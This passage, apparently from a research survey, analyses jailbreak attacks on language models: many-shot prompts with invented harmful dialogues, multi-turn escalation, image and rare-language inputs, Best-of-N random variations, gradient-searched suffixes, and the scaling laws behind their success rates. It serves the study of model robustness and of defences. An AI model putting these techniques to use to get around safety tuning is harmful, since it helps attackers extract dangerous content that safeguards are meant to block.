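A second objection is that a prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it. Wolf and colleagues reply that their proof includes a way to find one, by using text that the bad component would generate. With one further assumption, they show that most long enough samples of such text will work. The fine-tuned copy of Llama was an adequate substitute for the real component. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon usually cannot write pages of similar instructions to get the model started. The experiments with many examples, described below, show that attackers can often use text about other subjects instead.

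The context is also finite. If a prompt can hold at most $L$ sentences and none carries more than $d$ nats, the bad component never reaches even odds when $\log(1/\alpha)$ is well above $L\,d$. Wolf and colleagues agree that a length limit could protect a model in theory. But with 0.5 nats per sentence and room for 1,000 sentences, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $10^{-217}$, and a million-token context window holds tens of thousands of sentences. A limit short enough to help would also rule out much of what people use long contexts for.

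The objection that most affects these estimates is that each sentence may carry less evidence as the prompt grows. The thirtieth insult in a row probably adds little to the first twenty-nine. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to cases where the evidence falls with the position $n$ of the sentence as $d/n^{\eta}$, with $\eta$ below 1. The total still grows without limit, but more slowly. With $\eta = 0.5$, the attacker in the example needs about 210 sentences to reach even odds instead of 28. At $\eta = 1$, just outside their condition, the number exceeds 500 billion. If each sentence carried half as much evidence as the one before it, the total would never reach even 1 nat, and no prompt of this kind would be long enough to reach even odds.

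Training that made harmful examples less informative would therefore help more than training that only made harmful answers rarer. Wolf and colleagues found a hint that current training makes harmful examples more informative. Their estimate of the evidence per sentence was five times as high for the safety-tuned Llama as for the pretrained version, perhaps because tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive. If tuning reduces $\alpha$ from one in a hundred to one in a million but raises the evidence from 0.1 to 0.5 nats per sentence, the attacker needs 28 sentences, compared with 46 before tuning. The measurement covers only two behaviours in one family of models, and Wolf and colleagues present the idea only as a conjecture.

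### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., April 2024), the best-known evidence on length, describes an attack that directly uses a long context. The attacker invents a dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. The attacker then adds the real question at the end and sends everything as a single query. Each question-and-answer pair is called a "shot". The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, generated the dialogues with a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless.

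Against Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The harmful requests covered violent and hateful content, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. The success rate was still rising at about 70,000 tokens, the longest prompts tested on these requests. In another test, which used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the bad behaviour.

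The attack had only recently become practical. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, notes that context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and that some held a million or more a year later. The basic form of the attack also needed a programming interface, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps didn't let users insert invented assistant replies.

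Anil and colleagues found a regular relationship between the number of examples $n$ and the probability of a harmful answer:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. $C$ reflects the model's initial resistance, $a$ reflects how quickly the examples reduce it, and $K$ is a floor that more examples cannot lower. This is a power law, so multiplying the number of examples by a fixed factor always divides the part above the floor by a fixed factor. Suppose $a$ is 0.5, $K$ is zero and the left side is 10 with four examples. It falls to 5 with 16 examples, 2.5 with 64 and 1.25 with 256. For a single harmful answer, the corresponding probabilities are 0.005%, 0.7%, 8% and 29%.

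This differs from the simplest version of the mixture argument, in which every example adds the same evidence and the left side falls in a straight line, then drops quickly to almost nothing. A power law flattens out because each further example adds less than the one before. The comparison is rough, since Anil and colleagues measured the probability of particular answers, including their wording, and some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the examples. Still, the evidence from each new example seems to shrink as the input gets longer, in line with the objection to Wolf and colleagues' third premise, but slowly enough for a few hundred examples to succeed.

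The same kind of curve appeared in harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Among models of different sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, larger ones learned faster and so needed fewer examples. If the attack and ordinary learning from examples rely on the same mechanism, developers will find it hard to remove the attack without damaging that learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also found a power law for the attack in the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

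Researchers still disagree about how the examples have this effect. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes the mechanism as previously unexplained and proposes that the examples cause a drift similar to fine-tuning. It builds on theoretical work showing that attention can imitate the weight updates made during training. On this account, a long prompt can act much like a small change to the weights, although the weights stay fixed and the effect ends with the conversation.

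Anil and colleagues also tested whether the examples have to match the final question. When they asked about deception and used only examples about discrimination, the attack failed. When they drew examples from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as with matching examples. Most of the other categories showed the same pattern. An attacker therefore does not need samples of the information they want, which largely answers the objection that harmful prompts are hard to construct. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough set of examples might serve as a universal jailbreak.

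Changing the format of the dialogue seemed, overall, to make the attack stronger. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and translated the dialogue into another language. Each change shifted the starting point of the curve but had little effect on its slope. Adding one of Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives attacks reduced the number of examples needed. Adding an automatically optimized suffix helped the attack greatly when there were no examples but much less in long prompts, perhaps because such suffixes work only at a particular position.

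### What mitigation changed

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during ordinary safety tuning. Tuning raised $C$ but did not reduce $a$, so a harmful answer to a plain request became much less likely, but adding examples still weakened the model's resistance at the same rate. They then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested them on longer prompts. The result was the same whether the models learned from written answers or by reinforcement learning.

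If training leaves the exponent unchanged, it can only increase the number of examples the attack needs. When $K$ is zero, the number needed to reach a given probability is proportional to $C^{1/a}$. With $a = 0.5$, doubling $C$ quadruples the number, from 256 to 1,024. That may be enough to protect a model with a short context, but a second attack that lowers $C$ can bring the number back down. In terms of the mixture argument, training had made the bad component rarer without making each example less informative. Anil and colleagues left open whether a different kind of training could reduce the exponent.

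Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. In one test, a prompt with 205 examples succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced this rate only to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after it reduced the rate to 2%. If every request had the same chance of success, the warnings would have lowered the log-odds of success by about 4.3 nats and the refusals by only 0.3.

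The pattern was similar for shorter attacks, but these results do not show whether a much longer prompt would overcome the warnings. Anil and colleagues had also not yet measured how much the warnings reduced a model's usefulness. Anthropic reported that it had put some mitigations in place and was having more success classifying and modifying prompts than with fine-tuning.

A newer defence, proposed in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, is meant to counter long prompts by adding a single fixed example of safe behaviour. Providers can add it easily because it requires no further training or access to the weights. However, a user running a downloaded model can leave it out.

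### Attacks spread over several turns

A chat user cannot write the assistant's replies but can influence them. In a multi-turn attack, the user often begins with questions that the model will answer and moves gradually towards the forbidden one. The mixture argument suggests that this order matters because a refusal makes the next refusal more likely, while a helpful answer to a borderline question becomes an example of the behaviour the attacker wants. These examples accumulate as they do in many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model writes the answers instead of the attacker.

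Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks. Across the models, between 2.2% and 64.9% of the single prompts succeeded, compared with 7.9% to 88.3% of the multi-turn attacks. The results for seven of the configurations show how much the models differed:

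| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but was more than twice as vulnerable over several turns. All three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks much better than single prompts. Refusals early in a conversation may have strengthened later ones, as Wolf and colleagues' result would suggest, but Conley and Chang did not test this explanation. Longer attacks are not always more effective, and a model's score on single prompts poorly predicts its behaviour in conversation.

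The two columns do not isolate the effect of length, because the sets of prompts differ in size and in how Cisco categorizes them, and an attacker who sees each reply can adapt the next message. Cisco also chose many of the prompts because they were difficult. The multi-turn figure is a share of attacks, and each conversation had about 4.8 of them, so it does not give the share of conversations that ended in a harmful answer. The tests left out the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, and the models tested are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

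Conley and Chang compared five strategies. Across all the models, gradual escalation succeeded least often, in 20.0% of attacks, and asking the model to adopt a persona succeeded most often, in 29.9%. The choice of model mattered far more, with success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differing by about 80 to 89 percentage points within each strategy.

In July 2026, The Next Web covered these tests in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. It reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and that success rates for 15 models ranged from 8% to 88%. That range matches the May report, where it covers every subject tested, including murder, requests to reveal hidden prompts and branded content. It is therefore not the success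 rate for questions about biological weapons, although the headline gives that impression. The five-turn result shows that such attacks can succeed on widely used products, but the article does not say how often they failed or how useful the answers were.

Cisco had found a more uniform pattern in open-weight models. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, the success rates of multi-turn attacks ranged from 25.9% against Google's model to 92.8% against Mistral's, two to ten times the rates for single prompts. Conley and Chang also cite GALA, an automated attacker that succeeded more than 90% of the time within five turns against the models its developers chose. None of these conversations came close to needing a full context window. A few turns can be enough when the attacker chooses each one in response to the last, whereas many-shot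 jailbreaking uses a fixed script and relies on many examples.

### Images, audio and rare languages

Many models now accept images and sound as well as text. These are converted into vectors that enter the same computation as the vectors for words, so an image can affect the next-token distribution just as a sentence can. These extra input types also greatly enlarge the set of possible inputs. Twenty tokens of text allow $10^{100}$ different inputs. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with the usual 256 levels for each of three colours, allows about $10^{7{,}200{,}000}$, and one second of ordinary digital speech, with 16,000 samples of 16 bits each, allows about $10^{77{,}000}$.

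As with text, most possible images are noise, and safety tuning can cover only a tiny part of them. Pixels also give an attacker finer control than words. Changing a word usually changes the meaning of a sentence, but small changes to thousands of pixels may be invisible to a person and still alter the vectors the model computes.

Using a rare language enlarges the input space in a different way, through mismatched generalization. As with Base64 requests, the attack works only if the model can read the text, so it can become more effective as models improve at languages that their safety tuning neglects.

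Safety tests cover much less of this space than attackers can use. Conley and Chang point out that AILuminate, a widely used benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, contains more than 43,000 adversarial prompts but tests each one in a single turn. Its developers list longer conversations and non-text inputs among the areas that still need work.

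## How repeated attempts turn rare failures into likely ones

A test that sends each harmful request once cannot show how well a model resists someone who keeps trying. Suppose a single attempt gets a harmful answer with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.1\%$, at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. For small $p$, an attacker needs about $0.7/p$ attempts for an even chance of success and about $3/p$ for a 95% chance, or 700 and 3,000 attempts in this case. If training makes harmful answers ten times rarer, the attacker needs about ten times as many queries, which a program can send without any extra skill on the attacker's part.

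The formula only works if the attempts differ, either because the model samples a new answer to the same text or because the attacker changes the text. Otherwise, every attempt repeats the first. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this mistake in an early run of their tests, where a hundred attempts with identical text at temperature 0 were equivalent to a single attempt. After they corrected it, a defence that stopped 99.8% of single attempts against a small Google model still failed on 12 of 100 harmful requests within a hundred attempts each. If every request had carried the same 0.2% risk per attempt, about 18 would have succeeded.

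### Why an average rate misleads

Differences in difficulty between requests would produce a shortfall like this. In an extreme case, half of all requests might succeed on 1% of attempts and the other half on 0.001%. The average is about 0.5%, for which the formula gives 99% success after 1,000 attempts. But by then nearly all of the easier half and only about 1% of the harder half will have succeeded, so the true figure is about 50%.

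For $K$ requests with success probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_K$, the correct calculation averages the chances of failure:

$$\text{ASR at } N = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^N$$

Using the average $p$ instead can only overstate the result. $(1-p)^N$ is convex in $p$ (it bends upwards), and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average (Jensen's inequality).

The 99% success rate is still correct for an attacker who picks a request at random for every attempt and would accept any harmful answer. A provider that wants to know whether its service will ever produce something harmful is in a similar position, so the easiest requests matter most to it. Estimating how many requests will eventually get a harmful answer depends mostly on the hardest ones.

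### A power law from unequal requests

Real requests do not fall into two groups, so researchers describe $p$ with a continuous distribution. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}$$

The constant $B(a,b)$ makes the total probability equal to 1. Let $F(N)$ be the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts, which is 1 minus the ASR at $N$. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over the distribution simply adds $N$ to the exponent of $(1-p)$, so the integral has the same form as before, with $b+N$ in place of $b$:

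$$F(N) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,b)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. The last step holds for large $N$ and gives a power law. With $a = 0.5$, making a hundred times as many attempts reduces the number of requests for which every attempt has failed to a tenth.

The exponent depends on how many requests are nearly impossible to break. After $N$ attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with $p$ below a small value $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^a$, so the share still unbroken is proportional to $N^{-a}$. When $a$ is small, many requests are very hard to break, so the attacker progresses slowly.

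Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that, under mild conditions, the unbroken share follows a power law with exponent $a$ if and only if the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{a-1}$. The distribution can have any shape elsewhere. For each request, the chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, and the slower power law appears only in the average over requests.

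### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies entirely on repeated attempts. A program makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as changes in capitalization, sends it to the target model, and has another model judge the response. It repeats this until a response is judged harmful or it reaches a limit. Unlike the attacks that adapt to each response, it doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones.

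The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and checked by hand every response the judge flagged. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much newer models have since replaced these 2024 models. The success rates include answers that were relevant but incomplete, although the team describes most of the successful answers as comprehensive.

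A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but 100 altered attempts raised the rate to 41%. If all the requests had been equally hard, the rate would have reached 99.5% after 1,000 attempts. It was only 78% after 10,000, which shows how much the requests differed in difficulty. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of requests that had resisted every attempt fell from 59% to 22%, equivalent to a power-law decline with an exponent of about 0.21. At that pace, halving the share again would take about 25 times as many attempts.

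Much of the difficulty comes from the request rather than the model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts they took, the rankings were usually similar across models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The exception was a Llama model protected by circuit breaking, training that tries to suppress harmful knowledge, for which the correlations were 0.3 to 0.5. Attacks on that model succeeded for 52% of the requests, compared with 94% for a Llama model without the protection.

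Both the altered text and the random sampling helped. Over 500 attempts, altering the text gave success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as resending the plain request, depending on the model. But when the team sent a successful text again, it worked only about 30% of the time. The changes had produced an input with a much higher $p$ than usual, but success still depended on random sampling. The researchers could not find a pattern that distinguished the successful changes from the others, either themselves or by using the attacked models.

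The attack also worked on speech and images, though less well on images. With 7,200 attempts, it succeeded on 56% of requests sent to GPT-4o as pictures of text, compared with 87% of those sent as text. Combining the random changes with many-shot jailbreaking cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with the formula $-\log(\text{ASR at } N) = A N^{-a}$. When the attack success rate (ASR) is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of requests not yet jailbroken, so the formula matches the power law from the Beta distribution. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. It consistently underestimated success against the models that proved most vulnerable.

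When Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed these data, the success rate for each request followed its own exponential curve, as the theory requires. They found the same pattern in small language models making repeated attempts at mathematics problems, so the power law is not specific to jailbreaks. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every request to it succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so the data contained no group of nearly impossible requests to slow that fall.

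### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Sending each request thousands of times is expensive, so developers want to extrapolate from small tests. Estimating each $p_i$ as the share of test attempts that succeeded and putting it into the formula underestimates the danger, because a request with no successes in the test gets an estimate of zero. A request with $p = 0.1\%$ has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

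Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting one Beta distribution to the success counts of all the requests together. The counts for moderately hard requests then indicate how many harder ones to expect. After $n$ test attempts per request, they predict

$$\text{ASR at } N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR at } n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

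Suppose an attack has succeeded on 75% of requests after 100 attempts, and $a$ is 0.37. Feng and colleagues fitted this value in one test of random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini. The formula predicts a success rate of $1 - 0.25 \times 0.1^{0.37}$, or about 89%, after 1,000 attempts. In that test, their method predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%, while the true rate was 92.6%.

The team repeated this for 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, using 10,000 real attempts per request to establish the true rates. The average error was 1.66 percentage points for their method and 12.04 for the obvious method. Some of these predictions were easy, since several combinations had true rates above 98%. Their method's largest error was about six points, and most of its errors were underestimates.

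The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 cases. The other three had borderline results or too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. Some requests may have $p = 0$, for example because a fixed filter blocks them. If such requests make up a share $\pi$ of the total, the ASR levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of approaching 100%. Feng and colleagues adapt their formula to this case. In practice, no finite test can distinguish a request that can never succeed from one that succeeds once in a million attempts.

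Comparing attacks on a single attempt can also rank them wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes succeeded more often on the first attempt than random text changes did. The random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffix-writing model, according to one judge. The suffix-writing model's fitted exponent was only 0.16, which means that its chance of success was close to zero on many requests.

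### Exponential growth under a strong attack

Halder and colleagues also find a power law when the attacker only resamples answers to plain requests, but the unbroken share falls exponentially when the attacker adds a strong adversarial string. They explain both results through the safest cases in the distribution.

Let $s = 1-p$ be the probability that a response is safe. Halder and colleagues assume that $s$ has an upper limit $\hat{s} = e^{-\mu}$ across all cases, and that the share of cases within a small relative distance $\epsilon$ of this limit is about $c\,\epsilon^{a}$. After many attempts, the unbroken share is then

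$$F(N) \approx c\,\Gamma(a+1)\,N^{-a}\,e^{-\mu N}$$

The exponential appears when we write $s = \hat{s}r$, with $r$ between 0 and 1. The chance of $N$ safe responses in a row is then $s^N = e^{-\mu N} r^N$. Since $r$ can come arbitrarily close to 1, averaging $r^N$ over the cases gives a power law, as it did with the Beta distribution. The average of $s^N$ is that power law times $e^{-\mu N}$.

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, then $\hat{s} = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, and only the power law remains. If an adversarial string instead leaves even the safest request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, then $\mu$ is about 0.01, and after 1,000 attempts the exponential factor alone divides the share of unbroken requests by more than 20,000. The exponential factor starts to dominate at around $a/\mu$ attempts, which is 50 in this example if $a = 0.5$.

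The experiments used strings from two automated attacks on open Llama and OLMo models. Under attack, the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from the power law, while a stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues list as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety tuning.

They also used the physics of disordered magnets to build a simplified mathematical model of how a string could have this effect. Possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the string pulls probability towards the unsafe ones. A weak pull leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong pull gives every request a minimum level of risk. The model shows that one mechanism can produce both outcomes, but its answers are sequences built from only two symbols, so it is an analogy for language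 models rather than evidence about them.

### The barrier model

Biroli disputes both parts of this account. He argues that the power law is only approximate, because its exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, and that the exponential part may come from using a short list of requests.

His barrier model treats a jailbreak like a particle escaping over a barrier. The attacker makes a random variation of a request, and one response to that variation is harmful with probability

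$$p = e^{-u - v/T}$$

(or 1, if the formula gives more). $T$ is the sampling temperature. Each request has a barrier $u$ that stays the same for every variation. A second barrier, $v$, changes with each variation and follows an exponential distribution whose mean depends on the request. Across requests, $u$ and the logarithm of that mean both follow normal distributions. The model's five parameters are the centre and spread of each normal distribution and the correlation between the two quantities.

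How quickly repeated attempts succeed depends on the effective barrier $E = -\log \bar{p}$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p$ over all variations of a request. In Biroli's fits, safety tuning raised the average effective barrier of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.72 to 4.40. That corresponds to a drop in the chance of success per attempt from 49% to about 1.2%, so an attacker would need roughly 40 times as many attempts against the tuned model on a typical request.

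The requests that survive $N$ attempts are mostly those with barriers above $\log N$. Their number would follow a power law in $N$ if it shrank by the same factor for every extra unit of barrier. In the barrier model, $E$ is approximately normal, so the number shrinks by a larger factor with each extra unit when barriers are very high, and the exponent rises roughly in proportion to $\log N$. The attacker's progress therefore speeds up compared with a power law, although no request becomes easier.

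To test this, Biroli attacked two safety-tuned Qwen models with 10,000 variations of each of 400 harmful requests. Most variations were made by adding noise directly to the model's internal representation of the words, which requires access to the weights. A smaller test that altered letters, as in Best-of-N, gave different numbers but the same general pattern.

The exponent did rise, from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model according to one automated judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 according to a stricter one. No single request made up more than half of the survivors in this range, so one unusually hard request cannot explain the rise. A rising exponent would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts fell short for the most vulnerable models.

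Biroli then fitted the barrier model to data from 100 variations per request and predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000. Across both models and three ways of judging harm, the predictions were off by an average factor of 1.05 to 1.23. The factor was about 1.25 to 1.95 for Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution and 1.4 to 20 for a fitted power law. However, Biroli's fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, which is three times as many as the largest attack it predicted. The comparison supports the shape of the curve, but does not show that a developer could estimate it from a small test.

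Biroli also found a direction in the 3-billion-parameter model's activations that partly predicted, before the model began to answer, how likely a variation was to succeed. Small changes to the input noise that moved the activations along this direction raised the jailbreak rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, while changes that moved them the opposite way lowered it to 2.2%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This supports the idea that each variation has its own barrier, which implies that sending a new variation is never less effective than resampling an old one, since an attacker who resamples may be stuck with a high barrier.

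### What temperature changes

Raising the temperature lowers $v/T$ but leaves $u$ unchanged. If a variation succeeds with probability $p(1)$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p(T) = e^{-u(1 - 1/T)}\,p(1)^{1/T}$$

If $p(1)$ is 1% and $u$ is 1.8, the predicted success rate at temperature 1.5 is 2.5%. It would be 4.6% if the whole barrier depended on temperature. Biroli interprets $u$ as a measure of how few routes lead to a harmful answer, which temperature does not affect, and $v$ as a measure of how improbable those routes are.

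He tested the formula on 100 requests at four temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, using the value of $u$ fitted at temperature 1. The formula's errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a model in which the whole barrier depends on temperature.

The formula fails at temperature 0. It predicts that the success rate falls to zero as $T$ approaches 0, because $v/T$ grows without limit, but Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N still worked at temperature 0. For text, the success rates after up to 10,000 attempts were between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. At temperature 0, a given text nearly always gets the same answer, but for some variations of the text that answer is harmful, and the attacker only has to find one of them. Fixing the temperature at a low value therefore reduces the variation from sampling, but the attacker can still vary the prompt.

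### What would settle the dispute

On any fixed list of requests, the share still unbroken must eventually fall exponentially with the number of attempts, $N$. Each attempt at the hardest request succeeds with some probability $p_{\min}$. After about $1/p_{\min}$ attempts, most of the other requests have been broken, and the unbroken share then falls as $(1-p_{\min})^N$. Halder and colleagues attribute this minimum risk to the model under attack, so a longer list would not remove it. Biroli treats it as a property of the list, since a longer list would contain harder requests.

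Biroli's explanation can account for why the exponential appears only under a strong attack. An adversarial string raises every $p$, including the smallest, which brings the exponential part within the range of the test. In his data, the exponential part began later when he used more of the 400 requests, as he predicted. But he did not test strong adversarial strings, and he says his model does not cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step. He has not shown that Halder and colleagues' explanation of their result is wrong.

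The obvious experiment would be to lengthen the list of requests while keeping the model, attack and judge fixed. As the list grows, $\mu$ should settle above zero if Halder and colleagues are right, and keep falling if Biroli is. The change could be hard to see. With the spread of barriers Biroli fitted for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a list 100 times as long would delay the exponential part by a factor of about nine. With the much narrower spread of the 3-billion-parameter model, the factor would be only two. A simple first step would be to draw samples of different sizes from the requests in Halder and colleagues' existing data and see whether the start of the exponential part moves.

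The judge also needs checking, because one that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would create an exponential part by itself. This is a concern for the hardest requests, where Biroli found that only 2 of the 97 responses that only his more lenient judge flagged were harmful.

### Extrapolating from a small test

Different laws can give similar predictions within the tested range of attempts but very different ones beyond it. The table compares three invented curves with the same value and slope at 100 attempts. The drifting curve uses Biroli's fitted barriers for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the exponential curve assumes that every request has at least a 0.1% chance of success per attempt.

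| Unbroken requests after | Power law | Drifting exponent | Power law with exponential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 attempts | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| 10,000 attempts | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.0003% |

At 1,000 attempts per request, a list of 400 requests could probably distinguish the power law from the other two curves, but not those two from each other. At 10,000 attempts, the expected number of requests with no successful attempt would be 15 under the power law, between one and two with the drifting exponent, and none with the exponential part. The result would depend on a few very hard requests, so longer lists are as important as more attempts.

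It is safer for developers to assume that a straight power law fitted to a small test will underestimate the attacker's success, as it does under both Biroli's account and Halder and colleagues' account of strong attacks. The main exception is when some requests can never succeed, but developers should have a specific reason to believe that, such as a filter that blocks the request every time. Based on the table, limiting an attacker to 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000 would leave about three times as many requests unbroken under the power law, and about 17 times as many with the drifting exponent.

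Someone worried about a service producing any harmful answer at all needs to look at the inputs where $p$ is highest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each of 100 to 1,000 test inputs about dangerous chemical and biological substances, even if the model refused nearly every time. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and used it to predict the highest probability among up to 90,000 new inputs of the same kind.

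This method underestimated the true maximum 34% of the time. A log-normal curve fitted to all the test inputs did so 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger. A curve that fits typical inputs well can evidently be wrong about extreme ones. The forecasts also assume that inputs in real use resemble the test inputs and that attackers do not adapt.

A developer can measure $p$ directly for a single request it considers especially dangerous. It needs none of these laws to do so, because that request's success rate follows $1-(1-p)^N$ whatever the other requests do. But measuring a small $p$ takes many attempts. If 3,000 attempts on one request all fail, the developer can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below 0.1%. If $p$ is just below that limit, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the provider bans the account first.

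## How attackers learn from each response

In a search, the attacker uses each response to help choose the next attempt, whereas Best-of-N jailbreaking only repeats and varies a request without learning from failed attempts. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate prompts works. Trying them one at a time would take about half a million queries on average, but if each response ruled out half of the remaining candidates, twenty queries would be enough.

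Real responses are rarely that informative, but most searches have the same structure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising ones and updates the method for proposing new inputs. A person, a simple program or another language model can run this loop. How quickly the attacker makes progress depends largely on the score, which in turn depends on what the attacker can see.

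### Bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a number on this. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn some hidden property $T$ from a visible signal $Z$. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ measures how much one response reduces the attacker's uncertainty about $T$, in bits. They argue that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

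$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a leak of 0.01 bits per query gives a minimum of about 660 queries, and a leak of 0.1 bits gives about 66.

This can't be a true minimum in every case. If $T$ is the result of a fair coin toss and the response states it, the response leaks one bit and a single query is enough, yet the formula gives a minimum of nearly seven. The proof doesn't justify the numerator when $T$ has only two values. The denominator is better justified, because $N$ responses can't leak more than $N$ times the most that one response can leak. Halving the maximum leak per response therefore doubles the minimum number of queries, whatever total the attacker needs.

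The experiments fit that weaker claim well. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models while varying what the attacker could see. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's written reasoning needed a few dozen. On a log-log plot, exact inverse proportion gives a slope of −1, and the attacks that adapted to the responses had average slopes between −1.03 and −0.97. Attacks that only paraphrased the request, without using the responses, had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so seeing more information did not consistently reduce the number of queries they needed.

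### Gradients and token probabilities

Someone who has the weights gets the richest feedback. A gradient shows how a small change to each number going into a calculation would change the result. Developers use gradients to adjust weights during training, but an attacker can leave the weights alone and compute gradients for the input instead. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used them to search for adversarial suffixes. The search tried to minimize

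$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

where $y^*$ is an opening that agrees to the request. If safety tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens, an attacker who gets past them has done most of the work.

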